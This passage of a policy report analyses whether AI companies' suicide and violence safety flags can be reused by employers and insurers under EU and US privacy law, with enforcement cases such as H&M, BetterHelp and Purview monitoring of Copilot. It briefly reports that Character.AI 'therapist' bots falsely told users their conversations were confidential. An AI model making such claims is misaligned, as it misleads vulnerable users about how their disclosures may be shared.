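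### Flags for violence, and the problem with consent

Flags for planned violence are harder to classify as health data. Wanting to hurt a former colleague is not an illness, and a record that a company banned a user for threats reveals nothing obvious about the user's health. A reviewer's notes would count if they mention delusions or mania, but otherwise the flag is probably ordinary personal data. Article 10 of the GDPR restricts the use of data about criminal convictions and offences, but it is unclear whether this covers a private company's suspicion about a crime that has not happened. Employers and gun licensing offices would have the most interest in flags for violence, which may also have the weakest protection.

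Where Article 9 applies, it restricts creating the flag as well as reusing it, so a company needs one of the article's exceptions before it scans every conversation for suicidal intent. Explicit consent suits a feature that users choose, such as OpenAI's trusted contact. It is a poor fit for monitoring everyone, because accepting general terms of service is not explicit consent to a health assessment. The exception for saving a life applies only when the person is unable to consent. Someone typing at a keyboard usually can, although some people in an acute crisis may not be able to.

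Meta made a related argument, citing the protection of vital interests as a reason to collect data to "combat harmful behaviour and promote security". Vital interests are one of the legal grounds in Article 6, and any processing of personal data needs such a ground. The ruling, available from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA) as *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, rejects that justification in principle but leaves the final check to the German court. The ruling doesn't condemn safety monitoring, because tracking people across websites is much less closely connected to saving lives than reading a message about suicide. But it suggests that a company cannot justify collecting data from everyone by pointing to occasional emergencies.

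The exception that fits best requires a law serving a substantial public interest, which a parliament would have to pass. The law could permit the detection of suicide risk and forbid any other use of the result. Without such a law, the rules view has a problem in Europe, because a strict regulator might find the monitoring itself unlawful, even if nobody had tried to reuse a flag.

### When producing a score counts as making a decision

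An AI company may say that it only produces scores and that the recipients make the decisions. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit information agency, used that defence in case C-634/21. A bank had refused credit to a consumer on the basis of a SCHUFA score. The consumer asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind the score and to erase data, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied Article 22 of the GDPR to credit scoring. The article generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. According to the National Law Review's summary, SCHUFA, the credit agency that produced the score, argued that any harm to the consumer came from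 the lender's independent decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* describes the court's concern about a gap in the consumer's rights. If only the bank made a decision, only the bank would have to explain it, and the bank generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew but would have had no duty to explain.

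Suppose a life insurer obtained suicide-risk scores from an AI company and refused every applicant above a threshold, though no insurer is known to have done this. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the AI company would be making an automated decision about each applicant and would have to explain how it reached the score. Because the score is health data, Article 22's exception for contracts would not apply, and the decision would need either explicit consent or a law in the substantial public interest.

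Article 22 applies only to solely automated decisions, and OpenAI has people review flagged conversations before it takes the serious steps. A reviewer who considers each case would probably take the flag outside the rule, though one who approves whatever the software suggests should not. An employer could also avoid the rule by treating the flag as one consideration among ten, so that its decision would not draw strongly on the flag. The flag might still decide the outcome, and the applicant would have trouble proving that it did.

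SCHUFA also produced its scores for lenders. An AI company makes a safety score for its own use, so the ruling would apply only once someone outside the company relied on the score. If an employer obtained a leaked score, it would be strange to hold that the AI company had decided whom to hire.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

All four rulings interpret the GDPR, which EU lawmakers can amend. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft would have undone much of the case law on inferences. According to Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package* (2025), it would have limited Article 9 to data that "directly reveal" a sensitive trait, excluding traits that a company had inferred.

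The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research organisation, applied the leaked wording to a hypothetical courier company that tracks employees' work phones. The company notices that one employee regularly visits a health clinic at lunchtime and infers that the employee has a health condition. Under the draft, that inference would have lost its special protection, and the employer could have kept it on file for decisions about promotions and assignments. The draft would have treated a suicide-risk score in much the same way.

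The Commission dropped this change before it published the proposal. Newman (2025) reported in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* that Anu Talus, who chairs the board of European data protection authorities, was "quite relieved". Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* confirms the deletion and calls the change the most controversial proposal in the leaked version.

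The published proposal did change the definition of personal data, which would have depended on whether a particular organisation could identify someone. An AI company might, for example, replace the names in a file of safety flags with random codes and give the file to an analytics firm. Under that definition, if the firm had no likely means of linking the codes to people, the flags would not be personal data for the firm, and the GDPR would not restrict what it did with them. In February 2026 the EDPB, which Talus chairs, and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers not to adopt the definition (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

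The member states agreed with them. By March, a draft compromise in the Council, where the national governments negotiate, had dropped the new definition and the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The governments' final position, announced on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for replacing names with codes, as White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

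None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The institutions can negotiate a final text only after that. The GDPR's definitions of personal data and health data are therefore unchanged as of December 2026, and the Council is not asking to narrow them.

Other parts of the package could still affect safety flags. The Council would make it easier to train AI models on personal data, including sensitive data if the company has safeguards. That would widen the use of flagged conversations for training, but it would not permit anyone to use them to judge a user's fitness. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* notes that the Commission's proposal would also amend the GDPR's rule on further use of data.

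A less conspicuous change concerns people's right to see the data a company holds on them. The Commission wants to clarify when a request abuses that right, and it would link abuse to requests made for purposes other than data protection. The EDPB and EDPS object to that link, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. Someone who suspects they lost a job because of a flag would request the file to contest the decision, which is arguably another purpose. Turki (2026), in the netzpolitik.org series *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work, and that a study from the European Trade Union Institute concludes the Omnibus would weaken employees' data protection.

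### The compatibility test on one example

Purpose limitation covers all personal data, so it protects even a flag that is not health data. To decide whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one, a company has to apply the test in Article 6(4) of the GDPR, which lists five factors and lets the company consider others.

In an invented case, a forklift driver in an EU country writes to a chatbot at home, on a personal account. A classifier flags the messages for self-harm, a reviewer agrees, and the AI company passes the flag and the driver's phone number to a crisis service. A colleague hears about it, and three months later the employer asks the AI company for the flag to decide whether the driver should keep operating a forklift.

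If the company told its users that it monitors conversations to get help to people in danger, passing the flag to the crisis service serves the original purpose and the test doesn't apply, though the company still needs an exception under Article 9. The employer wants the flag for a new purpose, so the company has to work through the test's factors.

It starts with the link between the two purposes. The employer's best argument is that both are about safety, because a forklift can injure other people. But the flag existed to help the driver, and the employer wants it for a decision that may go against the driver, so the link is weak even though both purposes can be called "safety".

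The company then considers the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the person. The driver confided in a chatbot at home and had no reason to expect the employer to read the result. Expectations would be different for a workplace account, since staff may know that administrators can see their conversations, but even then few would expect a self-harm flag to be used in a decision about their job.

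Another reason against disclosing the flag is that it is almost certainly health data under the three rulings on inferences. It would be health data even if the driver had been quoting song lyrics.

The driver could lose the job or face gossip for years, and colleagues who hear of the case may stop confiding in chatbots.

The last factor is whether there are safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). Encryption would protect the flag while it was being sent, but the employer could still read it. Pseudonymisation would defeat the purpose of the request, because the employer wants to know about this specific driver. The company could answer only "yes" and withhold the messages, but that answer would be enough for the driver to lose the job.

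The GDPR assigns no weights to the factors, so close cases depend on judgment. Here the purposes are clearly incompatible, because only the link between them gives the employer any support. Using the flag to improve the company's suicide detector might well be compatible with the original purpose, since the consequences for the driver would be slight and the company could remove the driver's name.

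The result could change if the driver consented to the new use, because Article 6(4) would then not require the test. The driver might want the employer to have the flag, for example to support a claim for sick leave. But consent has to be free, and an employee who faces suspension for refusing to sign has little choice. Similarly, according to the FRA text on the Meta case, a company's market dominance does not rule out valid consent, but it is an important factor, and the company has to prove that users consented freely.

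A specific law could also replace the test. A parliament might require AI companies to report self-harm flags for people in certain dangerous jobs, much as France's air accident investigators wanted doctors to report some pilots. Such a law would have to be necessary and proportionate to an aim the GDPR recognises, such as public security or the rights of other people, and it would still have to satisfy Article 9. It would be hard to show that handing over flags was necessary, because an occupational doctor could less intrusively examine the driver under professional secrecy and tell the employer only whether the driver is fit for the job.

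The test binds only the AI company. The employer would separately need its own legal basis for using the flag.

### Why HIPAA usually does not apply in the United States

HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, instead protects health information according to who holds it. Its privacy rules bind health insurers, clearinghouses that process medical claims, and doctors, hospitals and other providers that bill electronically. They also bind "business associates", companies that handle patient data for these organisations.

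HIPAA usually doesn't cover a company that offers a chatbot directly to the public. If a patient describes suicidal thoughts in an app that a hospital provides, HIPAA protects the message, and a technology company that runs the app for the hospital has to follow the rules too. If the same person types the same words into a personal ChatGPT account, HIPAA doesn't apply, no matter how sensitive the words are or how accurate any flag is. Christakis describes people confiding in systems that are "not governed by anything resembling professional secrecy", and for US users this limit on HIPAA is largely the reason.

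HIPAA also offers only limited protection against fitness judgments. It excludes employment records that a hospital or insurer holds in its role as an employer. And if a patient signs an authorisation for a doctor to send records to someone outside the health system, HIPAA generally stops protecting that copy once the recipient has it.

### State laws on inferred health data

Washington has come closest to the European position. Its My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers personal information that identifies someone's past, present or future physical or mental health status. It expressly includes information a company has derived from non-health data, for instance with an algorithm. A suicide-risk score from chat messages fits that description well. Hanson counts algorithmic conclusions about a user's mental state as protected health data under both the Washington act and Connecticut's privacy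 law.

Under the Washington act, a company may collect such data only if the person consents to a specified purpose, or as far as the company needs it to provide a service the person asked for. Sharing the data for other purposes requires separate consent, and selling it requires a signed authorisation. An AI company that gave a flag to a user's employer without the user's separate consent would break the law, even if the user had agreed to be flagged.

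Connecticut's definition depends more on how a company uses the data, since it covers personal data used to identify a physical or mental health condition or diagnosis. A company that runs a classifier to find suicidal users is arguably doing that. It could reply that suicidal intent is a risk or a state of mind, and that it never tried to identify a condition. Hanson's reading seems better, and the company's argument would be harder to make under Washington's broader phrase "health status".

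Both laws have gaps that matter for fitness judgments. They exclude people acting in an employment context, so an employee who confides in a workplace chatbot may have no protection under either. They also do not bind state agencies. California's general privacy law does cover employees, and it treats inferences about a person as personal information. But it mostly gives people a right to limit the use of sensitive data, while Washington requires their consent in advance.

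Washington's act may also fail to cover mistaken flags. It protects information that identifies a person's health status, and a company could argue that a false flag identifies nothing. That argument would be awkward to defend if the company also sold the flag as informative, but the statute doesn't explicitly settle the matter. The EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in the Meta case.

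Flags for violence are as hard to classify in these states as in Europe. Washington's act also permits companies to use and disclose health data to prevent or report illegal activity. This allows a referral to the police about a planned attack. It gives less basis for a referral about someone at risk of suicide, because suicide is not a crime.

Protection is weaker elsewhere. Some states with general privacy laws, such as Virginia, protect data that reveals a health "diagnosis". A classifier doesn't diagnose anyone, so a company could argue that its flags aren't covered. Many other states have no general privacy law, so a flag that can be protected health data in Seattle can be an ordinary business record a few hundred miles away.

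### Laws that require the inference and laws that restrict it

Washington and Connecticut both protect inferred health data and have companion chatbot laws. To comply with the chatbot laws, a company has to infer something about a user's mental health. Washington's privacy act defines "collect" to include inferring, so the company may make the inference only with consent or if it is necessary, even if it deletes the result immediately.

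Consent is an unreliable solution. If a user in Seattle refuses to let the company assess their mental health, the chatbot law makes no exception, and people who refuse may be among those who most need its protection. The company could turn the user away, but that would protect nobody. It would do better to argue that detection is necessary to provide the chatbot the user asked for, since it can't lawfully operate a companion chatbot without detection. That argument is fairly persuasive for the detection itself, but it is much weaker for keeping the score for seven years and doesn't support sharing the score with an employer.

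Connecticut's privacy law has an exception for immediate steps to protect someone's life or physical safety. This exception would cover an urgent call to a crisis service, but continuous scanning of millions of conversations, nearly all of them harmless, is harder to describe as an immediate step.

The limits of the technology make the conflict worse. Hanson cites tests in which language models handled explicit statements of suicidal intent well but were inconsistent with vaguer ones. Given a remark about wondering about death lately, with no thought of how or when, one model treated it as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. A company that wants to catch such remarks needs more context about the user, such as earlier conversations or changes in mood. Using that context means inferring more about more people's health, which the privacy laws try to limit.

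Training a better detector raises the same problem. Hanson points to Vermont's H 814, which requires companies to get revocable consent before they collect or share sensitive data. If people who use chatbots for mental health support refuse or withdraw consent, the training data will lack examples from the people the detector is supposed to recognise. Removing identities from the data is not an easy substitute, because HIPAA's standard method strips out 18 kinds of identifier and often removes context that a model needs to learn from. If developers keep the context, a capable model may be able to identify the writer.

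Lawmakers could resolve most of the conflict by writing the two kinds of law together. A single statute could authorise the inference for detecting a crisis and connecting the user to help, prohibit every other use of the result, and set a short deletion period. The state laws that Hanson describes were passed separately, so each company has to reconcile them itself.

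## Whether limits on purpose are enforced

A law against using safety flags for any other purpose protects users only if someone notices when a company breaks it and can impose a serious consequence. No regulator is known to have brought a case over a reused safety flag, so most of the evidence comes from the reuse of data that people gave to secure an account, get treatment or explain an absence from work. Regulators acted in most of these cases, but often years after the reuse began, and usually because a journalist or watchdog had exposed it or it had come to light by accident.

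### Notes on staff returning from sick leave

The case closest to a fitness judgment involved no AI. Team leaders at the clothing retailer H&M's service centre in Nuremberg held "Welcome Back Talks" with employees returning from holiday or sick leave, even after short absences. From at least 2014, they kept notes of what they heard, including symptoms and diagnoses. Some supervisors added family problems and religious beliefs picked up in casual conversation, and up to 50 other managers could read part of this material. The Hamburg data protection commissioner found that H&M combined the notes with evaluations of employees' work to build profiles, which it used in decisions about their employment. The commissioner's account appears in the EDPB's *Hamburg Commissioner Fines H&M 35.3 Million Euro for Data Protection Violations* (2020).

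An employee who mentioned a diagnosis in such a talk probably thought they were explaining an absence. They had no reason to expect the diagnosis to end up in a file that would affect their job.

In October 2019 a configuration error made the notes readable across the whole company for several hours. The commissioner learned of them from the press, ordered H&M to freeze the drive, and then obtained about 60 gigabytes of data. A year later, the commissioner fined H&M €35.3 million. H&M also apologised and agreed to pay the employees considerable compensation, which the commissioner called unprecedented.

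Another large employer kept very similar notes even after the fine. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, inspected an Amazon warehouse at Passo Corese, near Rome, in February 2026 and described its findings in *Provvedimento del 24 febbraio 2026*. Software there prompts managers to talk to staff who return from an absence. It relies partly on the Bradford Factor, which multiplies the number of days missed by the square of the number of separate absences. Ten one-day absences score 1,000 in total, while a single ten-day absence scores 10.

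Amazon managers typed summaries of their talks with workers into a free-text field. Since 2022 they had recorded one worker's Crohn's disease, another's pacemaker, the brain tumour of a worker's sister, and who had gone on strike. Amazon's policy was to keep the notes for as long as the person worked there and for up to ten years afterwards.

The Garante began its inquiry after media reports. Fifteen days after its inspectors first arrived, it barred Amazon from using the notes and gave the company a week to check its other Italian sites. It postponed any decision on a fine. The order relied mainly on an Italian rule that forbids employers to process facts irrelevant to a worker's professional aptitude. The rule is useful for safety flags because it binds the employer directly, and a regulator can apply it without determining why someone collected the data. The Garante did not need to show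 that Amazon had used the notes against anyone, and its order doesn't find that Amazon did.

### Security and health data used for advertising

The United States has no general federal law that limits companies to using data for the purposes they state. Enforcement falls mainly to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency that can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In the cases below, the FTC largely enforced limits that companies had set in their own privacy promises.

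In 2013 Twitter began asking users for a phone number or email address to secure their accounts, for instance to send a login code or unlock an account after suspicious activity. More than 140 million people supplied one between 2014 and 2019. According to the FTC, Twitter also let advertisers match these details against their own lists, or lists bought from data brokers, to reach particular people. Pixel Envy's *FTC Fines Twitter $150 Million for Using Security Features for Targeted Advertising* notes that Twitter disclosed the problem itself in 2019. In 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million.

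Twitter did this while under a 2011 FTC order, issued after two data breaches, that barred it from misrepresenting how it protected users' information. The reuse began within a few years of the order and lasted about five years, so formal supervision neither prevented nor exposed it. One of the 2022 remedies, which would appeal to people who hold the no-record view, required Twitter to offer login methods that don't need a phone number. An authentication app, for example, protects the account without giving the company anything to pass to advertisers.

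GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, had promised never to share health information with advertisers. In August 2019 it compiled lists of users who had bought particular medicines, including drugs for heart disease, and uploaded their contact details to Facebook to show them health-related advertisements. A consumer watchdog exposed GoodRx's practices in February 2020. Three years later the FTC announced a $1.5 million penalty and a permanent ban on sharing health data for advertising.

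BetterHelp, an online counselling service, handled data that is closer to a suicide flag. It used an intake questionnaire to match new customers with counsellors, and the questionnaire asked whether they had experienced depression or suicidal thoughts. BetterHelp promised to keep their health data private, but the FTC found that it sent email addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat and other advertising companies. For example, it used people's history of therapy to have Facebook find similar people and advertise to them. Fair, writing for the FTC, says that over 7 million people were affected.

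The website Jezebel reported on BetterHelp's data sharing in February 2020, according to Litigation Conferences, and BetterHelp falsely denied such reports. The FTC brought its case in March 2023. Healthcare Dive reported that BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million and did not have to admit wrongdoing.

GoodRx and BetterHelp let the recipients use the data for their own research and to improve their advertising, so the first reuse made others possible. All three companies used the data to sell things, and none is known to have used it to decide whether someone was fit for a job or insurance. But data that General Motors collected from drivers reached insurers.

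### Crisis Text Line and the gap for non-profits

Crisis Text Line, a US charity, lets people in crisis exchange text messages with a counsellor. These conversations resemble safety telemetry more closely than any of the data above does. The charity shared data from them with Loris AI, a company it had spun off to make customer service software and in which it held a stake. Loris used the data to help service agents understand how customers feel.

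Politico reported the arrangement on 28 January 2022, and Crisis Text Line said on 31 January that it would end the sharing, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Suicide hotline ends data sharing with own for-profit after ethics concerns*. The charity had at first defended the sharing as lawful and stressed that it removed identifying details. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, replied that commercial use of such messages "crosses an ethical line" no matter how thoroughly they are anonymized.

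Crisis Text Line had cited earlier praise from EPIC as proof that its methods were sound. The Verge's *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company* (2022) quotes EPIC's reply that its comments concerned sharing with academic researchers and were based on a discussion, without any technical review. Outside endorsements of AI companies' safeguards call for similar caution, because they can be sincere even if nobody has inspected the system.

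Publicity ended the sharing in three days, much faster than any regulator acted in the other cases. But the charity paid no penalty, and it was doubtful whether the FTC could have imposed one. The FTC Act covers corporations that operate for their own profit or that of their members, which generally excludes charities. Gooding and Kariotis identify this gap as a key concern in the case in Scientific American's *Mental Health Apps Are Not Keeping Your Data Safe*. The FTC can sometimes act against a nominal non-profit that delivers financial benefits to profit-making members, and it might have tried to argue that the charity's stake in Loris met this test. It would have had to win that argument before a court considered the sharing itself. The FTC had authority over Loris, an ordinary company, but Crisis Text Line had made the promises to the people texting.

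The gap could matter for chatbots because many crisis services are non-profits. Even when the system works as intended, a flag may leave the FTC's jurisdiction once an AI company passes it to one of them. State law can fill part of the gap. Washington's health data act, for example, has no general exemption for non-profits.

### Cases against chatbot makers

Italy has brought the best-known European cases against chatbot makers, and neither of the two that led to fines was decided on the reuse of safety-monitoring data. In April 2025 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, fined Luka, the developer of Replika, €5 million. It found that in February 2023 the company had identified no legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy, and did not check users' ages. Purpose limitation is not among the GDPR provisions that the EDPB lists as infringed. Luka had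 appealed by the time the Garante announced the fine. The Garante also opened an inquiry into how Luka trained the model behind Replika, which could be more directly relevant to secondary use.

According to *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, the OpenAI case began with press reports of a bug on 20 March 2023 that let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for training its models without a proper legal basis, failing to report the breach, and several other violations. None of the charges concerned purpose limitation.

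On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" system, the regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such establishment when the bug occurred, but Ireland's regulator recognised its Irish subsidiary as one in February 2024, nine months before the fine. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the court held that the Garante should have handed over the case then. The charges are still open, and Ireland's regulator can take them up.

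When the court ruled, three years after the bug, no other European regulator had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) documents this thin record but argues that regulators achieved a good deal without fines. After Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check within weeks. Ireland's regulator persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts for nearly a year. It also took X to court, and X agreed to stop using such posts to train its chatbot, Grok.

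These are successes for the rules view, but most of what regulators objected to was visible from outside the company, such as a missing privacy notice or a sign-up page that didn't ask for the user's age. The reuse of a flag happens inside a company or between two companies, and a regulator may have no reason to look for it until someone complains.

A smaller Italian case came closer to reusing an inference that was made to protect someone. Myndoor, a startup, makes an add-on for the workplace chat services Slack and Microsoft Teams that uses AI to estimate an employee's stress from the wording of their messages. The employer pays, but each employee decides whether to switch it on, and the individual results go only to the employee. Employers could, however, ask for a weekly report on overall stress levels if at least ten employees were using the add-on. One company had received such a report,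 but could not identify anyone from it.

In *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026*, the Garante warned that employers must not receive information about their staff that an AI system has inferred in this way. It cited the GDPR, Italian employment law and the EU AI Act's ban on systems that infer emotions at work. It closed the inquiry without finding a violation, according to Digital Policy Alert. No manager is known to have judged an individual by a Myndoor score, so the regulator was objecting to a possible reuse of the data. Even here, press reports prompted the inquiry. Those reports also named a supposed user of the add-on that, according to Myndoor, hadn't bought it.

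In the United States, the first private suit under Washington's My Health My Data Act, Maxwell v. Amazon, was filed in February 2025. It concerns location data that Amazon allegedly collected through software in other companies' phone apps, and it does not involve a chatbot. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies that offer chatbots, including OpenAI, to explain, among other things, how they use and share information from conversations. The FTC was gathering facts and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

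American regulators could bring a deception case against a chatbot company, as they did against BetterHelp. In *No license required*, the consumer advocates Hengesbach and Winters (2026) tested five "therapist" characters on Character.AI, a platform where users create chatbots and talk to them. All five claimed that the conversations were confidential, although the company's terms allow it to share users' data with third parties. Hengesbach and Winters want regulators to enforce existing laws against deception.

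However, such a case needs a false or misleading promise. A company that states clearly that it may share safety flags with "partners" will be much harder to accuse of deception. The FTC could still call the practice unfair, but it would have to show substantial harm that users couldn't reasonably avoid. EPIC and two other groups have written a model bill that would limit the use of chats to profile people, whatever the company's terms allow. Legislators have introduced it in several states.

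### How violations come to light

The table compares the older cases and Amazon's on the points that matter most for detection.

| Case | How long it ran before exposure | What exposed it | Time until a regulator acted | What happened to the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H&M | At least 5 years | A configuration error, then the press | About 1 year | Frozen and handed to the regulator |
| Amazon in Italy | Nearly 4 years | Media reports | 15 days from the first inspection | Amazon may no longer use the notes |
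| Twitter | About 5 years | Its own disclosure | Under 3 years | Twitter may not profit from it |
| GoodRx | About 3 years | A consumer watchdog | 3 years | GoodRx must tell recipients to delete it |
| BetterHelp | About 7 years | Jezebel | 3 years | BetterHelp must tell recipients to delete it |
| Crisis Text Line | Unclear | Politico | No known action | The charity asked Loris to delete it |

No regulator found any of these practices through a routine inspection. This small sample may exaggerate how much regulators depend on the press, because the cases are prominent and journalists are likely to have covered prominent cases. But the OpenAI and Myndoor inquiries also started with news reports.

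Some of these practices were easier for outsiders to detect than the sharing of safety flags would be. When a website sends data to Facebook, a researcher can often see the transmission in a browser, but nobody outside an AI company can watch an employee answer an insurer's email. The insurer may reject an applicant without giving a reason, or give a false one, and the applicant would need to suspect a flag before asking for the file. Exposure would probably depend on a whistleblower, a leak or a lawsuit.

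Enforcement can also come too late. A user whose flag reached an employer in the first year of a seven-year practice would have lost the job long before anyone investigated.

### Penalties and deletion

Twitter's $150 million payment was the largest among these cases. It was about 3% of the company's 2021 revenue, or roughly $1.07 for each user affected, according to The Media Leader's *Twitter fined 3% of revenue over targeted ads deception*. H&M's fine was around 0.2% of the group's annual sales. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover for the most serious violations.

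BetterHelp's $7.8 million payment also looks small beside what the company gained. The FTC found that the advertising brought in tens of thousands of paying customers, who were charged $60 to $90 a week. At the lowest price, 20,000 customers would have paid BetterHelp $7.8 million in six and a half weeks. That is revenue, not profit, and the company also had legal costs and bad publicity, but it would be hard to argue from these numbers that reusing the data was a bad business decision.

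Courts can overturn larger fines. In March 2026, shortly before the OpenAI ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon over targeted advertising. Cross-Border Data Forum reports that the judges largely agreed that Amazon had violated the GDPR but found that the regulator hadn't properly assessed fault and proportionality. The regulator can reconsider the case, which means more delay.

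For someone flagged by safety monitoring, deletion might matter more than a fine. The orders against GoodRx and BetterHelp require each company to tell recipients to delete the data and to follow a schedule limiting how long it keeps such data itself. An instruction to delete gives less assurance than proof of deletion, particularly where recipients have already used the data to improve their own products.

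Loris reportedly deleted the data it had received from Crisis Text Line, but Gooding and Kariotis could not establish whether it also deleted the algorithms it had trained on that data. Deleting training data does not remove what a model has learned from it, so the FTC has sometimes ordered companies to destroy the models as well. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage app, to delete the facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed using customers' pictures.

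That remedy would suit an insurer that had trained a pricing model on leaked safety flags. It would be harder to justify for an AI company that had unlawfully used flagged chats to improve its suicide detector, because destroying the detector could make other users less safe. A regulator might do better to let the company keep using the detector while it trained a replacement on lawful data.

Deletion also works better against advertising than against fitness judgments. An advertising platform that deletes a contact list can no longer use it. But a manager who has read that an employee was suicidal will remember it, and deleting the flag won't give a rejected applicant the job. Compensation can help, as it did at H&M, but only if the people affected can be identified.

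### Whether enforcement deters reuse that nobody sees

Supporters of the rules view can reply that this record consists almost entirely of failures because nobody announces it when a company's lawyers talk it out of selling safety flags. Johannes Caspar, the Hamburg commissioner, called the H&M fine "adequate and effective to deter companies" from violating their employees' privacy. If he is right, most of the benefit occurred at employers that never made the news.

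The reply is reasonable, but deterrence depends on the chance of getting caught as well as the size of the penalty. Suppose Twitter's managers had expected a 10% chance (an invented figure) of having to pay $150 million. The expected cost would have been $15 million. Twitter sold about $4.5 billion of advertising in 2021, so the reuse would have covered that cost by raising one year's sales by a third of one percent.

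Selling safety flags would probably bring an AI company far less than that relative to its revenue, and exposure could drive away people who confide in its chatbot, so even fairly weak enforcement might deter it. An employer or insurer, by contrast, could gain a lot by using a flag to avoid one bad hire or one large claim, and the person it turns away is unlikely to find out why. The argument from deterrence is therefore more convincing when applied to the companies that create flags than to the institutions that might want them.

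Two of the cases suggest that enforcement is not a strong deterrent. Twitter reused security data despite the 2011 order, and Amazon's managers in Italy were recording diagnoses less than two years after the H&M fine. Neither case shows how many other companies changed their behaviour.

Researchers could test this more directly by counting how many telehealth companies sent data to advertisers before and after the FTC's cases of early 2023, since tracking software on websites is visible from outside. Companies might have dropped the trackers for other reasons, so researchers would also need to count trackers on similar websites that hold no health data. If tracking fell only on the health sites, that would support the rules view, at least for reuse that outsiders can detect.

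To detect hidden reuse of safety data, regulators would have to inspect companies at random rather than wait for complaints. If they inspected 200 randomly chosen employers and found none that used safety flags, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of employers did, provided the inspections would have caught it. Testers could also create accounts whose messages trigger a flag, apply for jobs or insurance under the same names, and compare the results with those of matched applicants who have no flag. Civil-rights groups have long used paired applicants this way to detect housing discrimination. The testers would have to coordinate with the AI company's auditors so that staged crises didn't take reviewers away from real ones.

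Inspectors would also need reliable logs of who opened each flag and where they sent it. Without such logs, a company that had never shared a flag would have trouble proving it, and a company that had shared one could deny doing so, as BetterHelp did in 2020.

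## How safety data reaches employers and insurers

An employer may not need the AI company's flags to learn what its staff tell a chatbot. If staff use workplace accounts, the employer can search their conversations and produce its own flags. Insurers have no comparable access to customers' chats, but they routinely buy health and behavioural records from data brokers. For several years, some of those records came from cars whose owners had signed up for an emergency service.

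No employer or insurer is publicly known to have used a flag from an AI company's safety team. The closest cases are a Dutch dismissal over ChatGPT conversations, which did not involve safety monitoring, and General Motors' sale of driving data.

### What an employer can see in a workplace account

An employer has no login to an employee's personal account and no right to the AI company's records of it. With a workplace account, the employer is the customer, and its administrators can often search or export employees' conversations.

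Microsoft sells a tool called Purview Communication Compliance, which employers use to search staff messages for harassment, threats, leaks of confidential information and breaches of financial rules. Microsoft also publishes guidance on extending the search to conversations with AI.

Suppose an accountant asks Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to soften an email to a client, and adds that she hasn't slept for days and can't see a reason to go on. An administrator has already created a policy from the template "Detect Microsoft Copilot interactions", choosing which employees it covers and who reviews the results. The administrator can also set conditions, such as keywords or classifiers. With no conditions and a review rate of 100%, the policy picks up every exchange. Microsoft suggests this setting for organisations that want to learn how their staff use AI, but warns that the volume could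 exhaust their storage.

If the accountant's prompt matches the policy, it appears on a list of pending items. Copilot's answer gets a separate entry if it matches too. A reviewer who opens the item sees the whole message and can tag, escalate, resolve, download or export it. Downloading and exporting matter most for later reuse, since a downloaded copy can end up in a personnel file, where Purview's access controls no longer apply.

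Purview's controls are reasonable while a message stays in the system. Purview replaces usernames with pseudonyms by default, gives access only to reviewers who are named in the policy and hold particular roles, and keeps audit logs. But the employer assigns the roles and can change the pseudonym setting, and a message about a named client may identify its writer anyway.

Whether the software would flag the accountant's remark depends on how it is set up. Microsoft lists "content safety classifiers for Teams based on large language models" among the available conditions, but doesn't specify in this guidance which harms they detect. Its content-safety service for software developers covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, so a self-harm classifier is probably available to employers too. Even without one, an administrator could enter "suicide" and similar words as keywords.

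A considerate employer might do that to offer help. The reviewer could call the company's counselling service, and the accountant might be grateful. But the record of her crisis would sit in a system built to find misconduct, among items about harassment and leaked documents. Her manager might come across it when deciding whether to promote her, much as H&M's managers could read notes about their staff's illnesses.

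Purpose limitation gives less protection against an employer than against an AI company. The employer bought the software to find threats and harassment, so disciplining someone over a threat uses the data for its original purpose. The accountant has a better argument, because she broke no rule and a search for misconduct doesn't obviously justify a judgment about her health.

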